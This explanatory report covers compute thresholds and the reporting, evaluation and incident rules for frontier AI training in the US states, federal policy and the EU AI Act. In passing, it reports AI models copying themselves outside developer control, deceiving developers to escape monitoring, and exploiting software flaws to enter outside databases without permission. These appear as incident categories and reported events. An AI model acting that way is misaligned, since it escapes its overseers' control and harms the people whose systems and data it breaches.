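# How Reporting and Evaluation Rules for Frontier AI Training Spread Between Legal Systems

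## What is reported about a training run, and how rules spread between states

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the organisations that train them, known as developers. Nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. In October 2023 a US executive order required developers to notify the federal government of the largest models they were training or planned to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By then the European Union had adopted its AI Act and South Korea's National Assembly had passed a national AI statute. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws too. No treaty or international authority required any of these governments to legislate, but their laws resemble one another. They even use the same measure to determine who must comply, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

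### Counting the operations

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, the developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are short pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the computer compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this process over trillions of tokens, on tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually for two to six months. Developers call the long main phase pre-training. In the shorter phases that follow, called post-training, they train the model further on selected examples or reward it for good answers.

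Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. The count is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares it to the distance a car has travelled. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full capacity. At that rate, about a thousand of these chips would need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in the EU's Act. They estimate that the computing for such a run would cost roughly $7 million, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American and Korean rules, would cost $70 million. They call the rental price behind both estimates optimistic, and neither estimate includes staff or experiments.

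A developer can estimate the count before switching anything on. Making a prediction (the forward pass) costs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to change the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

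6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the EU threshold and below the American and Korean ones. With 2 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens the result is above all three:

6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP

The smaller example is close to a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) obtained 3.8 × 10^25 for this model from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They consider the difference small.

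N counts only active parameters, which matters because many recent models are "mixtures of experts" that send each token through only a fraction of the network. If the 2-trillion-parameter model used 200 billion parameters for each token, its total would drop to 2.4 × 10^25 operations, below the American and Korean thresholds.

In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) also accepts an estimate based on hardware: number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × the share of that speed achieved. In one worked example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At half of a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. Developers may use either method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent. For 23 models with both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A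 difference of that size matters little when thresholds are ten times apart, unless a run ends close to one of them.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than calculating the total, and two laws with the same numerical threshold can count different things. The EU counts computation that builds the model's capabilities before deployment, including fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and that re-measuring a model after every adjustment is impractical.

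### When each duty falls due

A threshold only switches duties on, and the duties fall due at different times.

The earliest report is a notification, in which the developer tells an authority that a run is planned, is under way or has passed the threshold. The American order of 2023 covered planned runs as well as current ones, and the EU allows two weeks from the moment the developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer must know this between one and four weeks before pre-training begins, because committing that many chips is expensive and nobody does it without a plan. They recommend a first notice at that point, a fuller one when training ends and another when the model is final. The first notice would give the type and number of chips, the expected duration and the basic architecture. They concede that it would reveal little about danger,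 since there is no model yet to examine, but it would give the authority time to start assembling testers, which may take four weeks.

Evaluation takes place once there is a model to test and before its release. The developer, an outside body or a government checks whether the model can, for instance, help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. At release, the developer publishes its safety framework (which states the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) or a summary of its test results. These documents are for customers, journalists and rivals as much as for officials.

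Incident reports come last, after something has gone wrong or nearly has. The European Commission interprets the duty to report incidents as covering serious security breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and a model copying itself outside the developer's control. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, advised legislators to begin by requiring reports for a short list of harms, because schemes in other industries had collected so many trivial reports that the useful ones were lost. It also cites low compliance with compulsory reporting in medicine, so a duty to report is weak evidence that an authority will hear of every incident.

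A state can impose one of these duties without the others. It can require developers to publish safety frameworks but learn of a new model only when the public does, or it can receive notice of every large training run but test none of the resulting models. When a second state borrows "the rule" from a first, it therefore matters a good deal which duty it has adopted.

### The case for a compute threshold, and its weaknesses

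The best argument for counting FLOP is that the figure can be known before training, as a duty to give notice before training requires. Bommasani and colleagues compare other measures a legislature might use: company size, the model's test results, and its number of users. Test results exist only after training, and user numbers only after release. Company size is known in advance, but the leading AI developers employ few people by ordinary business standards, and a headcount rule would cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out the technology.

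Heim and Koessler give several further advantages of using training compute as a threshold. Experiments have established "scaling laws", regular relationships in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, and capabilities tend to improve as the error falls. A developer that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a worse model, so the measure is hard to cheat. Companies that rent out chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design. High costs keep universities and small firms out of scope. The correlations between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk are all loose, so Heim and Koessler do not treat compute as a measure of danger. They want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, with tests then determining what safeguards those models need. The EU's Digital Services Act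 works in a comparable way. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society, but it does not imply that smaller platforms are harmless.

Critics doubt that compute thresholds will work even as a filter. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. There is good evidence that it changes. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the available compute every nine months. At that pace, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in two and a half years, without any developer trying to evade the threshold.

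Gains after the main training run are a more immediate difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the low end, the 400-billion-parameter example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would perform like a model trained with 1.8 × 10^26. That is above the American and Korean thresholds, but the model's official compute count would barely change. Developers have also begun to use more compute for post-training. Erben and colleagues put one post-training stage of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1 per cent of its pre-training compute, and the post-training of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at about 20 per cent of its total. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, acknowledge that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. *Prescriptive Scaling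 Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also notes that models with similar compute differ substantially in their benchmark scores after post-training by very different methods.

Models also use compute when they run, which is called inference. A model that reasons at length, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can solve problems it would fail in a single try. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU's Act, the revoked American order and the British plans impose no duties based on inference compute. Ansari suggests that a capability worth 10^26 training FLOP might need only 10^24 if the model uses more inference, though the figure is only an illustration. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) says that a model of GPT-4's level with 100,000 times the usual inference compute might be unable to use most of it. It also explains that legislators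 cannot simply add inference to the training count, because the total would depend on how each customer uses the model, which a developer cannot report in advance.

Caputo (2025) took the argument furthest in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, citing reports that pre-training was running short of good data and warning that if it stalled, more companies would reach the frontier by other routes and regulators would lose track of them. Researchers disputed the premise at the time. The legal difficulty exists whether or not pre-training has stalled, because reasoning methods add capability on top of pre-training and the compute count therefore understates the finished model's capability.

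A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 (range 45 to 148) and 165 above the EU's lower threshold. For this reason, Erben and colleagues would raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and aim to cover the ten or twenty most advanced models, a number that a regulator can properly examine.

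Some of the evidence supports a lower threshold and some a higher one. Much of the disagreement arises because the threshold's purpose is unsettled. It should rise with the largest training runs if the aim is an early look at the newest models, but fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm. The second aim would soon bring in hundreds of models, and no single threshold can serve both. Despite the criticisms, compute can still serve as a simple trigger for light duties such as notice, since reporting a harmless model wastes only a little paperwork. An order to withhold a model or rebuild its safeguards needs evidence from the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues, who share most of the critics' worries, likewise accept compute only as a first screen.

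### How a rule travels

Political scientists speak of policy diffusion when one government's choice makes others more or less likely to choose the same. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), by Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, examines why so many countries turned to free markets and democracy within a few decades. It sets out four mechanisms of diffusion: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

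Coercion means that a stronger party penalizes others for not adopting a rule or rewards them for adopting it. In 1984 the US Congress told the states that they would lose part of their federal highway money unless they set the drinking age at 21, and by 1988 all of them had. Signs of coercion include an explicit threat or payment, objections from adopters before they gave way, and a retreat from the rule once the pressure lifts.

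When rules spread through competition, a government adopts them because its rivals for the same investment have done so. Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Simmons (2006) studied treaties in which developing countries promise to protect foreign investors, and found that a country was more likely to sign when its direct economic competitors had signed. The order of adoption points to competition because it follows business rivals more closely than neighbours or allies. Competition can tighten rules, but it can also loosen them if developers can credibly threaten to leave.

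Governments can learn from another state's policy only once it has produced results. In 1997, Mexico began paying poor families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics, and it compared villages that received the payments with villages that had to wait. The favourable findings helped persuade other governments to start similar programmes. Officials who are learning from a policy cite its outcomes, wait for them if necessary, and change the parts that went badly.

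In emulation, a government copies a rule that respected governments have in order to raise its own standing. Martha Finnemore (1993) showed that science ministries spread around the world after UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural body, began to promote them, and that even countries with hardly any scientists set them up. Borrowed wording that has no function in its new setting is a good sign of emulation, especially when nobody in the legislature asked what the rule had achieved elsewhere.

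In practice, the mechanisms leave overlapping traces. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) tried to separate them using the antismoking rules of 675 American cities. They found all four at work, with the effect of imitation, their word for emulation, fading soonest. There are too few AI laws for that kind of statistical analysis, so the remaining evidence is in drafts, committee records, dates and the wording of the laws. It is also possible that the rules did not spread at all. Max Weber pointed out that people in a street who open their umbrellas at the same time are responding to the rain, not to one another, and several governments may likewise have responded separately to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A shared figure such as 10^26 makes coincidence unlikely, but it does little to identify the mechanism. Maldonado observes that no model on the market had crossed that line when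 the American order first used it, so the figure can hardly have begun as a lesson from experience. Later adopters may have copied it out of deference, or to spare developers a second set of calculations.

Lawyers call a rule that moves in this way a legal transplant, and its new form depends partly on the legal system that receives it. In common-law systems, such as those of England and nearly all American states, court decisions are a source of law, and legislators who expect judges to read a statute closely tend to write definitions, figures and exceptions into it. In civil-law systems, which include most of continental Europe and South Korea, a statute more often states the principle and leaves the figures to a government decree, which ministers can amend without returning to parliament. The EU has members from both traditions but delegates in a similar way. The Commission can change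 the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, whereas California's statute, Maldonado notes, requires only an annual reassessment. An American state's attorney general typically sues and a judge sets the penalty, while a civil-law regulator more often issues the order and the fine itself, which the company may then challenge in court. These are differences of degree, because American agencies also write binding regulations, although federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute after a 2024 Supreme Court ruling. Someone comparing the American and Korean versions of a borrowed rule may therefore find the American one entirely in the statute and the Korean one in a decree issued months later.

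## United States: a revoked federal order and three state laws

When President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, so Section 4.2 of the order relied on the Defense Production Act. This 1950 statute lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public safety.

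Such a company had to tell the Commerce Department about any current or planned training and how it was protecting the work from theft and sabotage. It also had to report who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them, along with the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order did not require the company to publish anything.

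The order left the exact definition of these models to the department. Until the department defined them, a model counted if its developer had trained it with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

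In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had begun to compel these reports. That September the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to notify the bureau each quarter of any run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or expected to start within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions about the run, its security and any test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau thought that at most fifteen companies would have to report.

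The rule never became final. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reports. By then, a state legislature had already taken up the threshold.

### California makes the threshold permanent

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. It kept the order's threshold and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations", and later gained a second condition, that the training must have cost more than $100 million. The bill would have required much more of developers than the order did. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, send a copy to the state's attorney general, and ensure it could shut the model down completely. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical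 harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify".

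Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It has no shutdown requirement, no ban on releasing dangerous models, and no obligations for developers before training starts. Instead, it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework of their own design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that in other states, up to June 2026, the strictest bills also failed, and those that passed were modest and close to what the industry already did. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, likewise reports that legislators returned with narrower bills after governors vetoed or otherwise stopped the broad ones.

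The 10^26 threshold survived these changes, although the federal order had set it only until the Commerce Department found something better. SB 53 replaced training cost as the second condition with revenue of more than $500 million a year. This condition separates "large frontier developers", who have most of the duties, from other frontier developers. SB 53 also expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. It omits the lower threshold for biological models and the reports on computing clusters.

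### New York and Illinois borrow the wording

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The first version was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost of $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the changes would bring the act closer to California's law. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

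The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the entire first text and replaced it. Much of the new text comes from California's law. Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires, and both list four kinds of "critical safety incident" in the same order. Although wildfires are a much smaller concern in New York, its opening findings name "wildfire forecasting and prevention" among the benefits of AI, as California's do.

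New York's law contains a cross-reference error that probably has the same origin. California's law covers safety frameworks and confidential summaries of risks from internal use in one section, and a later clause cites that section to exempt the summaries from public-records requests. New York moved the summaries to a different section, but its exemption still cites the section on frameworks.

Hochul accepted California's terms two weeks before SB 53 took effect, when nobody had filed a report under it, so learning from results can't explain this borrowing. She presented the common text as a unified benchmark for the leading technology states, and it also helped developers, who could now use one set of definitions in both states. Copying for uniformity doesn't fit neatly under any of the four mechanisms of diffusion. It is closest to competition, because a state that requires much more than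 California has to worry about what developers will do.

Illinois followed in the summer of 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which drew on both the California and New York laws. Like California's law, it requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Whistleblower protection also comes from California. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the size of the fines and a compulsory company disclosure statement come from New York. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as largely tracking the other two laws, with a compulsory outside audit as the main addition.

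| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million ("large") | Same | Same |
| What large developers publish | Safety framework; report on each new model, with a summary of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
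| What developers file | Incident reports; if large, also summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
| With whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident and audit reports also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for the same risk |
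| Other deadlines | Model report by the day of release; internal-use summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule | Same; disclosure statement every two years | Same; disclosure statement every year; audit report within 30 days of receiving it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |

The different deadlines may matter less than they appear to, because a developer that has to describe an incident to New York within 72 hours has little reason to wait the 15 days California allows. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since frontier developers sell their models in all of them. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* agrees, and expects many companies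 to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue for a first violation, and the leading developers earn many times as much. The first version of New York's law set the maximum at $10 million, rising to $30 million. In all three states the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but does not face these fines if it fails to. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out, California also allows employees to sue if their employer punishes them for raising a concern.

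All three laws define a reportable incident too narrowly. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report it only when the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. The developer must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely.

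If a model broke into another company's database and copied customer records, these definitions would probably not require a report unless the model also deceived its developer in that way. The European Commission, by contrast, reads the EU duty as covering stolen weights and self-copying models, whether or not anyone was injured.

### No state requires notice of a training run

None of the three statutes requires a developer to tell anyone that it is planning a training run, has begun one or has passed 10^26 operations. Yet all three regulate companies that are still training their first frontier model. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training with the intention of passing the threshold, and in Illinois the definition also includes a person who "initiates the training of" a frontier model.

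The disclosure statement in New York and Illinois is the nearest thing to advance notice. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current one. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to list models or training runs.

Officials may learn a little more from the summaries of internal risks. Developers often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before selling it, and officials could learn of it from a quarterly summary, though the model would already exist by then. Developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how much officials learn depends on how the developer assesses that risk.

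The American duty to give notice of planned training runs therefore ended with the federal order. SB 1047 would have restored something like it, because developers would have had to publish a protocol before training, which would have alerted the attorney general. No later bill that passed included this requirement, but regulators might still be able to add it. New York allows the new office to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency, and both disclosure clauses require developers to provide whatever information the agency requests. An official could try to use either power to ask about planned runs, although a developer might object that the legislature intended to require only a description of the company.

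### Outside evaluation: proposed, dropped and restored

Three state bills included outside audits of developers at some stage, but none of these requirements became law. SB 1047 would have required an annual "independent audit of compliance" from 2026, but the governor vetoed the bill. Early drafts of RAISE also required audits, which the final law omits, as MultiState notes. In California, a 2025 draft of SB 53 delayed mandatory audits until 2030, and legislators removed them shortly before the final vote.

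The version that passed makes outside evaluation optional. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks, and its report on each new model must include "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that uses none can apparently comply by saying so. New York and Illinois adopted both phrases, but Illinois also restored the audit.

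Illinois requires large developers to hire a third-party auditor each year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on its findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

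This audit covers whether a company follows its own framework, and the auditor need not test any model. If a developer's framework commits it to testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether the tests took place and whether the right managers saw the results before release. The statute doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether they were hard enough, so a developer with an undemanding framework may pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework. The audit still has some value, because outsiders otherwise have only the developer's word that it follows its own rules.

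Finding auditors is also a practical problem. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards come mainly from financial accounting, and few firms have experience with frontier models. In 2026 California turned to the auditors themselves, through two bills from 2025. In its 2025 text, SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, with some protection in lawsuits for developers that obtained a certificate. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a public register of AI auditors, rules on their independence and a way to report misconduct. Neither 2025 text would have required frontier developers to commission an audit. The bills sought to establish trustworthy auditors first, whereas Illinois required audits and allowed 18 months for auditors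 to become available.

Other governments are considering similar bodies. Virginia's SB 384 directs officials to study "independent verification organizations", private auditors working under government supervision, and a draft federal bill would require large developers to hire federally licensed ones, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### The first reviews of the state laws

The most extensive review is *Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) start from what they call an evidence dilemma: legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, but waiting leaves the public exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes companies produce evidence that later laws can be based on. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the reasons for them, and the state gains the means to check their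 claims.

They say much now depends on choices the statute leaves open, such as how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They call the law a critical first step but say California needs more capacity to evaluate models, a way to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate its own research. They mention models that have already exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, events that the narrow definition of an incident can miss.

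The people who worked on the review are one reason it deserves attention, but also a reason for some caution. Singer was also one of the main writers of the California report that "trust but verify" comes from. Other contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state emergency office that receives SB 53's incident reports.

John Bailey reaches a compatible conclusion from a free-market position in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), his comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He finds that they share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. He thinks compulsory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and he values it for holding developers to their safety commitments.

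Reviewers from two very different institutions approve of disclosure as a beginning, but neither had much experience with these laws to draw on. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and the first official incident summaries are due in January 2027 in California, January 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. If other states copy the laws before then, they will again be copying a text whose effects nobody has measured. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, already plans to reintroduce a bill with published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees.

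### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, which American lawyers call pre-emption. Federal agencies can sometimes do the same by regulation if Congress has given them the power. A president can't do it by executive order alone, which has shaped the dispute because Congress has so far refused to act.

Congress considered banning state AI regulation twice in 2025. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban from a budget bill, and supporters later withdrew a second version from the annual defence bill after public opposition. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, asked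 for comments on a theory that federal law already pre-empts some state AI statutes by implication. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state AI laws.

No court had settled the point by the end of November 2026, but pressure can work without a ruling. Colorado replaced its broader AI Act of 2024 with a weaker law in May, while suits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The federal lawsuit and the threat to funds look like what researchers who study diffusion call coercion, though here the stronger government wants states to drop a rule rather than adopt one. California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws, and Illinois passed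 its law six months after the order.

The main argument for pre-emption is that companies can't comply with fifty sets of rules. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, spoke of 1,200 state bills "going in 50 different directions". Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth* counters that most bills never pass, and that only 33 of the 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, makes a better case by pointing to conflicting definitions and to laws that require age checks while restricting the data needed to perform them. But his examples come from online safety. The three frontier laws have nearly the same definitions, and their overlap means that a developer has to repeat some paperwork and, in Illinois, undergo an audit.

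All three state laws allow developers to meet some or all of their requirements by following federal rules. In California and New York, regulators can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Developers can then follow the federal standard to satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty, although they must still send New York copies of the reports. Under SB 315, federal compliance can satisfy the whole act, but only if the federal rules also include equivalent independent audits.

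The mention of guidance documents means that even a voluntary federal standard could qualify if it were equivalent. A developer that opted into such a standard and then failed to meet it would be breaking state law. None of the three states recognizes another state's rules in this way, so a developer has to report the same incident to all three.

Congress has begun to borrow from the states. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft "Great American AI Act". Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes it as nationalising the states' approach to frontier models while blocking certain state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the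 dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan also sponsor the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Its section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of the three state laws.

The November 2026 elections changed that clause's prospects by giving Democrats control of the House of Representatives from January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline calling for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would displace weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline under floor preemption but might lose it under section 9(b). Butler also wants Congress to build on the strongest state protections. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal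 government but objects to freezing state law for three years, a period he calls "a lifetime in AI".

Any such bill still needs the Senate's approval and, unless Congress can override a veto, the signature of a president who wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Tam's *United States* reports that at the end of November none of the compulsory proposals had become law and the federal government was still relying on voluntary measures, including a White House accord with leading companies. Under the outline's test, a court or an agency would have to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal floor, though an Illinois audit and a federal inspection might protect the public in quite different ways.

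## European Union: one regulation for 27 states

Chapter V of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to give notice of a frontier model before its training run begins, which no American state requires. Providers are organisations that develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the EU market under their own name. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, the proposal mainly covered particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The governments of the member states and the European Parliament added Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025).

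The chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for models.

### Notice before training

The chapter sets two levels of obligations. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training takes more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and customers.

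The second level covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". To classify a model before it exists, the Act currently presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise (European Commission, *Article 51*).

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The last phrase makes this a duty to give advance notice. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts and, if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, to send the notice within two weeks. A provider with a lower estimate has to keep counting. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24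 FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning before release. The new total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two weeks start when the company knows that the model will reach the threshold.

The notice can be very short. Under the guidelines, a provider should state its estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it calculated the estimate. The American order of 2023 called for far more. A European official learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but little about what it may be able to do. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can learn more if providers cooperate informally during training, which it encourages. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model anyway and fine the company.

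Companies that modify someone else's model are mostly exempt. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP.

### Contesting the classification, and designation below the threshold

A provider can argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The European Commission does not accept planned safeguards as a reason, because a capable model with safeguards still needs someone to check that they work. The provider must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, those obligations end on the day it informs the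 provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting an argument, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision and hear the provider's reply.

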